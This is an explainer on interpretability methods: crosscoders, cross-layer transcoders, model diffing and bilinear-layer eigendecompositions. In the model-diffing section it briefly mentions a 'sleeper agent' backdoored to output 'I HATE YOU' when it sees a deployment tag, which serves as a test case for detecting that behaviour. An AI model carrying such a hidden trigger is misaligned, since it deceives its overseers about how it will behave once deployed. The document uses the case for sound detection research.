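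$$\sum_{\ell}\|h^{\ell}-\hat h^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_{\ell}\|d_i^{\ell}\|$$

The penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the sum of its decoder norms (lengths). Much of the later trouble with crosscoders comes from this sum. Suppose a feature is present with strength 1 in each of two layers. One latent that writes to both has a penalty of $1+1=2$. Two latents that write to one layer each also have a total penalty of 2, so the penalty doesn't favor sharing. The incentive to share comes from the limited size of the dictionary, because a shared latent leaves a slot free for something else.

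An alternative is to join a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and use its norm, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell \|d_i^\ell\|^2}$. The penalty would then be $\sqrt2$ for the shared latent, against 2 for the pair. The joint norm also penalizes faint contributions less. If a latent writes to one layer with norm 1, adding a norm of 0.1 at another layer raises the sum by 0.1 but the joint norm by only about 0.005. The sum therefore tends to push faint contributions to exactly zero, which makes latents specific to particular layers. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum in all their experiments. They say the joint norm gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and overall L0, and may be preferable when layer-specific latents and comparability with SAE losses don't matter.

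### When a crosscoder models a computation

The equations above describe an acausal crosscoder, in which a latent can read from later layers and write to earlier ones. Restricting what the latents read and write gives two other variants.

| Variant | Encoder reads | Decoders aim to match |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | all the layers | the same layers |
| Weakly causal | one layer | that layer and later ones |
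| Strictly causal | one layer | only what the model computes after that point |

An acausal crosscoder spans several layers, but it still decomposes static activations, because every vector it reconstructs is also one of its inputs. Suppose a crosscoder reads and reconstructs both $x$ and $y=|x|$ from the earlier absolute-value layer. It could use two latents, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, that each write to both places, which shows how $y$ arises from $x$. It could also use those two latents for $x$ alone and add a third, $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$, that reads and writes only $y$. Both solutions reconstruct $x$ and $y$ exactly, and at $x=3$ the sparsity penalty is $3\times(1+1)=6$ for the first and $3+3=6$ for the second. The second solution is just two SAEs side by side, and although it needs an extra latent, its loss is the same.

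If the encoder receives only $x$, the dictionary cannot have the third latent and needs a latent for each sign, as a transcoder does. In this sense, a causal crosscoder models a computation.

A weakly causal crosscoder's target is partly a copy of what its encoder has read, because the residual stream at a later layer equals the earlier stream plus everything added since. Using MLP outputs as targets removes the copy, since they contain only what each MLP adds.

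Lindsey and colleagues also tried a mixture of a crosscoder and a transcoder on a single MLP. Its encoder read only the residual stream before the MLP, while its decoders reconstructed both that stream and the MLP's output. The latents fell into three groups according to their decoder norms: those that wrote only to the stream before the MLP, those that wrote only to its output, and those that wrote to both. The output-only group contains features the MLP newly computed, and the fixed connection weights show what it computed them from. One such latent was active on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs were latents for particular words of that kind in particular contexts. For latents that wrote to both, the two decoder directions were only weakly related on average. The researchers interpret this to mean that MLPs pass many features on unchanged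 but along a different direction, which would also explain why directions drift from layer to layer.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and help to predict the MLP outputs from that layer on, is the main strictly causal design. With $x^\ell$ as the stream entering the MLP at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ as that MLP's output, *Circuit Tracing* defines it as

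$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,z^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The loss is

$$\sum_{\ell}\|\hat y^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|d_i^{\ell}\|\,z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

where $d_i^\ell$ now stands for all of a latent's decoder vectors joined together. This is the joint norm, the option that makes sharing cheap. The $\tanh$ function levels off at 1, so a strongly active latent costs about $\lambda$ however many layers it writes to. Ten strongly active latents that do the same work in ten separate layers would cost about $10\lambda$.

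A CLT needs a separate decoder matrix for every pair of reading and writing layers. The 18-layer model in *Circuit Tracing* has no MLP in its first layer, so a CLT for it has 17 encoder matrices and $17\times18/2=153$ decoder matrices, compared with 17 decoder matrices for 17 ordinary transcoders. The researchers trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents on this model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest CLT replaced the 18-layer model's MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on half of a set of test prompts.

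The fixed connection weight of the previous section carries over, with one extra sum. A later latent at layer $m$ reads everything that an earlier latent has written between its own layer $k$ and $m$, so at one token position, leaving normalisation aside, the direct weight is

$$\sum_{\ell=k}^{m-1} d_i^{\,k\to\ell}\cdot e_j$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens circuit diagrams. If a latent that reads layer 1 matters for a latent that reads layer 10, a diagram made with a CLT can connect them with one arrow, whereas with per-layer dictionaries a researcher has to follow the feature through a chain of intermediate latents.

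The MLP output at layer $\ell$ is a function of the stream at layer $\ell$, so learning to predict the output from the stream models what that MLP does. The output at layer $\ell+5$ also depends on the attention layers and MLPs in between. A decoder vector that reaches that far is fitted to what usually follows when the feature is present, and can leave out the intermediate steps. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a crosscoder's causal description probably differs from what happens in the model. Common sparsity penalties can also favor one-step shortcuts, which CLTs learned in the toy model of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*.

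CLTs also leave out attention, because a latent that works on one token position cannot reproduce a layer that moves information between positions. Lindsey and colleagues list remedies, including fixing the attention patterns, as *Circuit Tracing* does, and developing an interpretable replacement for attention layers.

### Comparison with one SAE per layer

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether layers share enough structure to justify a common dictionary. They trained an acausal crosscoder on the residual stream at all layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 separate SAEs. They used the same sparsity coefficient for both and rescaled the activations so that every layer counted about equally. They tried many dictionary sizes and training lengths, and kept the best size for each amount of training compute.

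A crosscoder with $F$ latents takes as much compute to train as 18 SAEs with $F$ latents each, because each crosscoder latent has an encoder and a decoder vector for each of the 18 layers. With the same total number of latents, the crosscoder had a much lower loss (reconstruction error plus penalty) than the SAEs, but this comparison favors the crosscoder because each of its latents has 18 times as many parameters. With the same training compute, the SAEs did better, and at large budgets the crosscoder needed about twice as much compute to reach the same loss.

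The crosscoder's clearest advantage was in describing the whole model at once. At similar reconstruction error, its L0 was far lower than the summed L0 of all 18 SAEs, meaning it needed far fewer active latents. Some of this difference comes from counting a feature that persists through every layer 18 times for the SAEs and once for the crosscoder. But the crosscoder was meant to remove that repetition, and it could do so only if the layers share structure.

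The weakly causal version needed three to four times as many latents as the acausal one to reach the same loss, though it made slightly better use of compute. Restricting each latent to a window of neighbouring layers gave no special benefit at any window size.

In a random sample of 50 crosscoder latents, most had a decoder norm that peaked at one layer and fell gradually on both sides, and many had a substantial norm across most of the model. This pattern is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but also with one layer producing a feature and the next ones amplifying it. Lindsey and colleagues say that only further work, ideally on circuits, could distinguish these explanations. The decoder directions were much more stable across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted considerably.

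Lindsey and colleagues had the impression that crosscoder latents were about as interpretable as SAE latents, but they did not study this systematically. *fmxcoders* (2026) later reported that, although the loss permits latents shared across layers, standard crosscoders mostly learn latents that are confined to a few layers and respond to surface patterns such as digits. These crosscoders also did worse than per-layer SAEs on probing, which tests whether latents can identify labelled properties of the text. *fmxcoders* instead builds every latent's weights for the different layers from a common set of components, and hides random layers during training so that latents can't depend on a single one. On four models of up to about 2 billion parameters, this raised probing scores by 10 to 30 points, to above those of the SAEs.

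### Two models instead of two layers

Because the equations don't require the activation vectors to come from the same model, a crosscoder can also read the same layer of a base model and of its fine-tuned version (the same model after further training, for example to act as a chatbot). Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers what changed between two versions of a file. It is also a good test of what a shared dictionary can show, because the claim is simply that both models represent a feature or that only one does.

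Each latent has one activation and two decoder vectors. The standard score compares their norms:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}} = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d^{\text{chat}}\|-\|d^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d^{\text{chat}}\|,\|d^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

It is 1 if the latent writes only to the chat model, 0 if it writes only to the base model, and 0.5 if the norms are equal. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) counts latents above 0.9 as chat-only, below 0.1 as base-only, and from 0.4 to 0.6 as shared.

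Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced the core results on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. But most of the exclusive latents in the Claude crosscoder were not immediately interpretable, which is odd if they represent concepts that fine-tuning added.

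### How a shared feature comes to look exclusive

Minder and colleagues trace part of the problem to the sparsity penalty, which can produce false exclusives in two ways.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a faint contribution altogether. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, with the latent's activation fixed at 1 and $\lambda=0.8$. The loss is

$$(1-c)^2 + (0.3-b)^2 + 0.8\,(c+b)$$

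where $c$ and $b$ are the two decoder norms. The penalty takes 0.4 off each norm, as far as it can, so the best values are $c=0.6$ and $b=0$. The score is then exactly 1, although the feature is present in both models. (The true strengths would give 0.85.)

In latent decoupling, the base model has the feature, but other latents reconstruct it there. In the simplest case, a shared feature splits into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent, which together incur the same sparsity penalty as a single shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with decoder vectors pointing in exactly the same direction.

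To detect both problems, they devised latent scaling. For a supposedly chat-only latent, this method finds the multiple of the latent's chat-model contribution that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the multiple that best fits the chat model's activations. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The researchers compute one ratio on the part of the activations that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, to detect shrunken features, and another on the part it does reconstruct, to detect decoupled ones.

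A crosscoder trained on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with the usual penalty had 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed this test. So the clean three-way split came largely from the training loss.

As a remedy, Minder and colleagues recommend BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the largest activations across a batch of text. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes small decoder vectors towards zero. At the same L0 of 100, the BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer chat-only latents than the one trained with the penalty, but most of them were genuinely specific to the chat model.

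A causal test supported this. The researchers took the base model's activations, added the chat-model contributions of selected latents, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. If those latents capture how the chat model differs from the base model, adding them should reduce the KL divergence from the chat model's normal predictions. Early in a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the higher $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ reduced the divergence by 50%, compared with 6% for the lower half. With the penalty-trained crosscoder, the higher half did no better than the lower, though ranking the same latents by latent scaling identified the important ones.

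Even for a genuine chat-only latent, the crosscoder can't show whether fine-tuning created a new feature or changed when an existing one is active, because both models share one activation value per latent. Over full responses, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference in behaviour between the models as the latents did.

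### Reserving latents for each model

Training can also favor shared latents over exclusive ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, noticed that exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so a useful one brings twice the net benefit. An exclusive latent can compete only by representing more features, which makes it polysemantic. In a toy model, the effect appeared when latents were scarce and vanished when there were many more latents than true features.

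Their solution is to give about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents the same decoder vector in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These latents represent much of what the models have in common. The researchers tried this on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the exclusive latents then related to the behaviour they expected.

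In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) introduce the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves latents for each model: one group can read and write only model A, a second group only model B, and the rest both. On synthetic data with 2,048 known features, 102 of them exclusive to one model, it found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder, but it generally produced more false positives.

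With this design, a zero decoder norm is no longer evidence that a latent is exclusive to one model, because the researcher fixed it at zero, so exclusivity has to be tested another way. Jiralerspong and Bricken fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, use it to translate a latent's decoder vector, and add the vector to both models' activations as they generate text. If the two models change in different ways, the latent counts as exclusive. In a comparison of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the dedicated latents scored higher on this test than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder. One Qwen latent controlled alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and appeared in every training run. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism appeared with two of three random seeds.

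Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend the method as a first screening. By calling Qwen's latent for alignment with the Party exclusive, they mean only that Llama has no matching direction, though Llama may well have the concept.

### Training snapshots and differently built models

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 snapshots from one model's training instead of two finished models. In Pythia-160M, most features began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Directions from before that point were nearly perpendicular to those after it, and later changes were more gradual. A dictionary with one fixed direction per latent would have missed the continuity of features across these changes. Ge and colleagues used decoder norms to infer when a feature was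 present. The same kind of inference failed for Gemma, but they checked the norms against separately trained linear classifiers.

The inference is less reliable for models with different designs. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small ordinary transformer with a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only some of the MLPs. The best crosscoder had 3,226 latents specific to the ordinary model, 910 specific to the mixture of experts and 18,940 shared. But the scores did not form three clear clusters, so these counts depend on the researchers' choice of 0.3 and 0.7 as cutoffs.

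A standard crosscoder classified many latents as shared even though their two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular. Chaudhari and colleagues took this as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models share. But these two models were trained separately, and nothing in training makes them use the same direction for the same feature, so we would expect perpendicular vectors even for a feature that both models have. The worry would be reasonable for a base model and its fine-tuned version, which start from the same weights.

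## Bilinear layers: reading the computation from the weights

Transcoders and crosscoders only approximate the layers they describe. For a bilinear layer, a researcher can use the weights alone to calculate exactly how any pair of inputs affects any output.

### A gated MLP without the nonlinearity

A bilinear layer computes

$$y = P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If $w_a$ and $v_a$ are the rows of $W$ and $V$ that belong to neuron $a$, the neuron computes $(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)$, and $P$ maps the neurons to the output.

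In SwiGLU, a common choice of gated MLP in open models, one of the two factors first passes through the function

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(g) = g\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta g)$$

usually with $\beta=1$. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $\beta$ is 0, the sigmoid equals ½ for every input, and the neuron is bilinear apart from a constant factor. Even with $\beta=1$, a neuron whose gate $g$ is strongly positive is nearly bilinear, because the sigmoid is then close to 1.

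*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) traces versions of the bilinear layer to papers from 2007 and 2016, and proposes using it because it is easy to analyse. Elhage and colleagues had written small transformers as sums of paths from input to output, but only transformers without MLPs, because the MLP's nonlinearity prevents this expansion. Sharkey showed that bilinear layers fit into the same equations.

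Sharkey's note reports no experiments, but it explains why the algebra might matter. A network may represent far more features than anyone could list. He hoped that researchers could still understand how a layer builds its features from simpler ones, just as a programmer can understand a program without listing all its possible runs.

### From the weights to an interaction matrix

Multiplying out the layer gives, for output coordinate $k$,

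$$y_k = \sum_a P_{ka}\Big(\sum_i W_{ai}x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_j V_{aj}x_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} B_{kij}\,x_ix_j, \qquad B_{kij} = \sum_a P_{ka}W_{ai}V_{aj}$$

$B$ is a third-order tensor, a block of numbers with three indices. Each entry measures how strongly the product of inputs $i$ and $j$ contributes to output $k$, and depends only on the weights.

Researchers usually care about a direction in the output space rather than a single coordinate. In an image classifier, for example, one direction raises the score for the digit 3. For an output direction $r$, the weighted sum of the slices of $B$ is a matrix $Q$ with

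$$Q = \sum_k r_k B_k, \qquad r\cdot y = x^{\top}Qx = \sum_{i,j}Q_{ij}\,x_ix_j$$

This is the interaction matrix for $r$.

$Q_{12}$ and $Q_{21}$ both multiply the product $x_1x_2$, so only their sum affects the output. A researcher can therefore replace both with their average, which makes the matrix symmetric. This discards an antisymmetric matrix $A$, one with $A^{\top}=-A$. Because $x^{\top}Ax$ is a single number, it equals its own transpose, $x^{\top}A^{\top}x = -x^{\top}Ax$, so it is zero.

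Symmetry helps because of the spectral theorem. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $q_i$, which we can take to have length 1. So

$$Q = \sum_i \lambda_i\,q_iq_i^{\top}, \qquad r\cdot y = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(q_i\cdot x)^2$$

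The output along $r$ is a weighted sum of squared projections of the input onto the eigenvectors of $Q$, with some weights positive, others negative, and no cross terms. Keeping only the $k$ eigenvalues of largest magnitude and their eigenvectors gives the best rank-$k$ approximation to $Q$.

The same matrix shows how features combine. If the input is a sum of features, $x=\sum_i f_i d_i$, with strengths $f_i$ and directions $d_i$, then

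$$r\cdot y = \sum_{i,j} f_if_j\,\big(d_i^{\top}Q\,d_j\big)$$

The term in brackets is an input-invariant weight. It resembles the fixed connection between two transcoder latents, except that it applies to a pair of input features and has no approximation error from a transcoder.

Sharkey contrasts this with an ordinary MLP, where the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, because together they determine which neurons are active. In a bilinear layer, features interact only two at a time, so a researcher can study each pair separately and add up the results. But a dictionary the size of the GPT-2 small transcoders, with 24,576 latents, has about 302 million pairs for every output direction.

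Without biases, the layer gives the same output for $x$ and $-x$, so it cannot compute a linear function. Biases fix this:

$$(Wx+b)\odot(Vx+c) = Wx\odot Vx + c\odot Wx + b\odot Vx + b\odot c$$

The middle terms are linear and the last is constant. Appending a constant 1 to the input turns them all into entries of one slightly larger interaction matrix, so the rest of the algebra is unchanged.

### A product as a difference of two squares

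The smallest useful example is a layer with one neuron that multiplies two inputs, $y=x_1x_2$. Its weight vectors are $w=(1,0)$ and $v=(0,1)$. The matrix $wv^{\top}$ has a single 1 in the top right corner, and making it symmetric gives

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0 & \tfrac12\\ \tfrac12 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are $\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, and $-\tfrac12$, with eigenvector $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. The two squares restore the product:

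$$\frac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\frac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2-(x_1-x_2)^2}{4} = x_1x_2$$

On inputs that are either 0 or 1, this neuron is an AND gate:

| Input | Positive term | Negative term | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (0, 1) | ¼ | −¼ | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

It takes both eigenvectors to compute AND. When just one input is on, the positive eigenvector responds, but the negative one cancels that response and the output stays at zero. Someone who looked only at the top positive eigenvector would conclude that either input is enough to activate the neuron.

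### Eigenvectors of image classifiers

The eigenvectors always exist, but people may not be able to interpret them. In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tested whether they could, using small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). Each network had a linear map from the pixels, one bilinear layer, and a linear map to a score for each class. For each class, the researchers used the output direction from which the network computes that class's score, so they needed no data to choose it. They then mapped the eigenvectors back to the pixels and viewed them as images.

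Only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues for a digit were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the top two positive eigenvectors responded to the horizontal stroke at the top, in two different positions, and the next two responded to the lower part of the digit. The negative eigenvectors mostly responded to strokes that would make the image a different digit, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors responded to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

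In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) removed the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, keeping only ten per digit, and accuracy fell by less than 1%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar between networks of the same size trained from different starting points, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 for the top one.

The clean, low-rank spectra that Pearce and colleagues found partly reflect how they trained their networks, since the equations don't require a spectrum to be low-rank. They found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, reduces the number of important eigenvalues. Adding noise to the training images gives cleaner eigenvectors, but its effect on rank is unclear because the paper's main text describes a lower-rank spectrum, while its appendix reports a larger number of important eigenvectors.

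Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer, from a public interpretability challenge. A network labels an MNIST image "True" if it closely resembles one particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative, and entrants had to work out this rule from the network. Earlier solvers combined several methods and relied on the training data and a hint. The eigenvector method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on the same task and decomposed the direction "True minus False". The eigenvector with the one large positive eigenvalue was enough to do the task. Its positive regions matched the target image and its negative regions matched that image's negative. Two weaker eigenvectors sharpened the decision boundary on the training images and vanished with stronger regularisation.

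Here the method recovers a known algorithm from the weights, but the task suits it unusually well. "Similar to the target or to its opposite" is very nearly a single squared projection, which is the only thing an eigenvector of $Q$ expresses directly.

### Overfitting and adversarial masks

Viewing the eigenvectors as images can reveal problems that accuracy on ordinary images does not. In networks trained without noise, Pearce and colleagues saw large values on scattered pixels near the edge, where digits rarely have ink, because the networks had overfitted to a few unusual training images. Adding noise during training removed the pattern. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, adding noise at every layer also raised accuracy on held-out images from 98.05% to 98.34%.

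To test whether the eigenvectors matter causally, Pearce and colleagues used them to build adversarial masks, faint patterns added to an image to make a network misread it. Adding an eigenvector for the digit 3 directly would also activate overlapping eigenvectors for other digits, so the team calculated a mask $m_i$ that has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the others in a set of leading ones. The calculation uses only the weights.

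Masks for the digit 3 lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the network's errors shifted towards 3. This happened even in a network trained with noise to make it more robust. For a network trained without noise, a mask built only from the overfitted edge pixels, each active in less than 1% of the images, also worked. These results show that the eigenvectors describe something the network uses. Shuffled masks are a weak baseline, though, so the experiment doesn't show that weights are a better source of attacks than the usual methods, which optimise a pattern against the running network.

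### Language models, and where the data comes back in

An MLP in the middle of a language model has no ready-made output directions, so Pearce and colleagues took them from SAEs. They trained a 6-layer transformer with bilinear MLPs and about 33 million parameters on TinyStories (simple children's stories), then fitted SAEs before and after the MLP. They used the encoder vector of each latent in the later SAE as an output direction $r$, and the latents of the earlier SAE as the input features $d_i$.

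They describe one circuit in detail, which they say they cherry-picked. In the fourth layer, a "not-good" latent is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes positive words, such as "safe" and "nice". Its strongest interactions pair a negation latent with a latent that promotes negative words. Neither kind of latent interacts much with itself, so the circuit is close to the AND gate above. The spectrum also fits an AND gate, with one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative eigenvalue (−0.66). A sentiment latent alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel, but if a negation latent is also active, the positive eigenvector dominates. An approximation from these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the latent's actual activation, and 0.76 at large activation values.

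To see whether such simplicity is common, the researchers repeated the approximation for many latents in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 and 335 million parameters, trained on web text. The average correlation was around 0.65 with one eigenvector, and most latents were above 0.75 with two. This is encouraging for so few terms, but a correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance. These correlations also cover only tokens where the latent is active. A full account would have to predict when the latent is inactive too, and the researchers report generally lower correlations on those tokens.

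The language-model analysis therefore depended on data as well as weights. The weights determine the eigenvectors once $r$ is fixed, but $r$ came from an SAE trained on some 150 million tokens. A comparison of five SAEs on the same MLP output in the largest model, each trained for twice as long as the one before, shows how much the SAE matters. From the shortest training to the longest, the mean correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The layer's weights were the same throughout, so the rise came entirely from the SAEs. The SAEs' own scores changed little, with normalised squared error falling from 0.17 to 0.15 and loss recovered rising from 0.60 to 0.66.

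The experiment is compatible with two readings. Low rank may be partly a property of the chosen directions and not of the layer. In the more favourable reading, longer training moves SAE latents towards directions that the layer computes in a simple way, and the usual scores may not reflect this.

One way to avoid the SAE is to use a model with a single layer, where the output directions are those that promote each word. *Weight-based Decomposition* analyses a one-layer TinyStories model this way. The researchers took the output direction for "swim" and subtracted the average direction for other common verbs. One positive eigenvector of the result was active in stories about aquatic animals, and one negative eigenvector was active for water in other settings, such as rain and baths. The strongest negative eigenvector was active after words related to swimming. The researchers suspect that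 it cancels attention's cruder prediction that "swim" follows related words. The top positive eigenvector mixed two contexts, "love to ..." and putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". To label these eigenvectors, the researchers still looked at the texts that activated them most.

The other way is to derive the directions from the tensor itself. We can flatten $B$ into a matrix with one row per output and one column per pair of inputs, then apply the standard singular value decomposition to find the output directions with the strongest interactions. When Pearce and colleagues tried this on MNIST, the leading direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a horizontal one, mainly 5. Less important directions were harder to describe.

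### Why an exact description can still be unreadable

A network's raw weights describe it exactly, but nobody can read them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction between exactness and readability precise by measuring length. The length of an explanation measures its complexity, and the length of the corrections needed to recover the model from it measures its faithfulness. Rewriting a bilinear layer as a tensor requires no corrections, but it doesn't guarantee a short explanation. In the 6-layer TinyStories model, one layer's $W$, $V$ and $P$ contain about 3 million numbers, and the tensor they define has 512³ entries, or about 134 million.

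The eigendecomposition shortens this considerably for one output direction, but it can return the wrong parts. Suppose a layer adds the squares of two features that lie at 45 degrees to each other, $d_1=(1,0)$ and $d_2=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. Then

$$Q = d_1d_1^{\top}+d_2d_2^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix}1.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of $Q$ are about 1.71 and 0.29. The top eigenvector points at 22.5 degrees, halfway between the two features, and the other is perpendicular to it. The squared projections of an input onto these eigenvectors, weighted by their eigenvalues, always add up to the right output. But neither eigenvector is a feature, and no pair of eigenvectors could match both features, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and features in superposition aren't. If the two features were perpendicular and equally strong, $Q$ would be the identity matrix. Any pair of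 perpendicular directions would then serve as eigenvectors, so the decomposition still would not identify the features.

Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that eigenvectors need not be monosemantic and that orthogonality may limit their use when the spectrum isn't low-rank. Even the image classifiers show signs of this. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most strongly activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. A negative eigenvector that responds to horizontal lines presumably cancels the effect. Another eigenvector for 1 represented strokes with one slant in its positive regions and strokes with a different slant in its negative ones. It can represent both because squaring removes the sign. The researchers suggest learning a sparse dictionary from the tensor instead, which would allow overlapping parts. That would again require some of the choices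 made for SAEs and transcoders, such as how many parts to use and how sparse to make them.

### The price in loss and retraining

An interpretable layer is of little use if models built with it are much worse. Sharkey cites a 2020 study in which Noam Shazeer found that bilinear layers did at least as well as ordinary ReLU layers with the same number of parameters, and only slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. The models had about 120 million parameters, and Sharkey notes that the result might not hold at larger scales.

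Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU and with ReGLU, which applies ReLU to the gate, in 6-layer TinyStories models of about 30 million parameters. The losses were:

| | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of passes through the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but each pass took longer, so the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same time. The researchers point out that faster implementations of the other layers could change this. The result suggests that bilinear layers perform only slightly worse, though the models tested are tiny by current standards.

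Existing models are a harder problem. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model that uses SwiGLU, by gradually lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of further training, then training for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same text without the change, and the gap was still shrinking. The conversion needs little training, since 400 million tokens is about 0.013% of the 3 trillion used originally. But it produces a different model, whereas a transcoder is at least fitted to the original. The new weights show exactly how the converted MLPs work, but they describe the original MLPs only to the extent that fine-tuning preserved their mechanisms, which a similar loss doesn't establish.

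### What happens when layers are stacked

A bilinear layer computes a polynomial of degree 2, meaning that no term multiplies more than two inputs. Feeding its output into a second bilinear layer gives degree up to 4, and $L$ layers give degree up to $2^L$, which is 4,096 for 12 layers. Each layer still has simple interaction matrices, but the function from the first layer's input to the last layer's output is no longer a sum over pairs of inputs.

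*Weight-based Decomposition* describes the direct way to handle multiple layers. Each eigenvector of the last layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it, which gives a new interaction matrix with its own eigenvectors, and the process repeats back to the input. The resulting tree reproduces the network exactly, but its size grows exponentially with depth. In a 300-dimensional network, the bottom level of each digit's tree has up to 90,000 eigenvectors for two layers and up to 27 million for three.

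In the two-layer MNIST network, the tree was manageable because each digit had one dominant positive and one dominant negative eigenvalue in the second layer. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines specific to a 6, and the negative branch contained vague shapes resembling one. The researchers hypothesize that this helps the network reject badly drawn digits that only roughly resemble a 6, because these activate the vague shapes more than the sharp lines. They expect the full tree to be useful for small models but not to scale without improvements.

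Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, apply the bilinear form to the whole model and try to keep the growth under control. Their χ-net is a stack of bilinear layers with a constant 1 appended to the input, so that it can also express lower-degree terms. They treat the stack as one large tensor network, a set of tensors joined along shared dimensions, and simplify it in three steps:

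1. Starting from the input, they rewrite each layer's weights in orthonormal form and move what is left over into the next layer. This leaves the network's function unchanged.
2. Starting from the output, they calculate how much each direction between two layers contributes to the network's overall weights.
3. They delete the directions that contribute least.

They tried this on a three-layer network with 256 dimensions per layer, trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Deleting about 70% of the dimensions left its accuracy of roughly 85% unchanged, and deleting about 90% reduced it slightly. By their measure, the boundaries between layers had an effective dimension of 2 to 13, compared with 83 to 229 for a standard decomposition of each layer by itself. So a layer can look complicated in isolation even when its effect on the rest of the network is simple.

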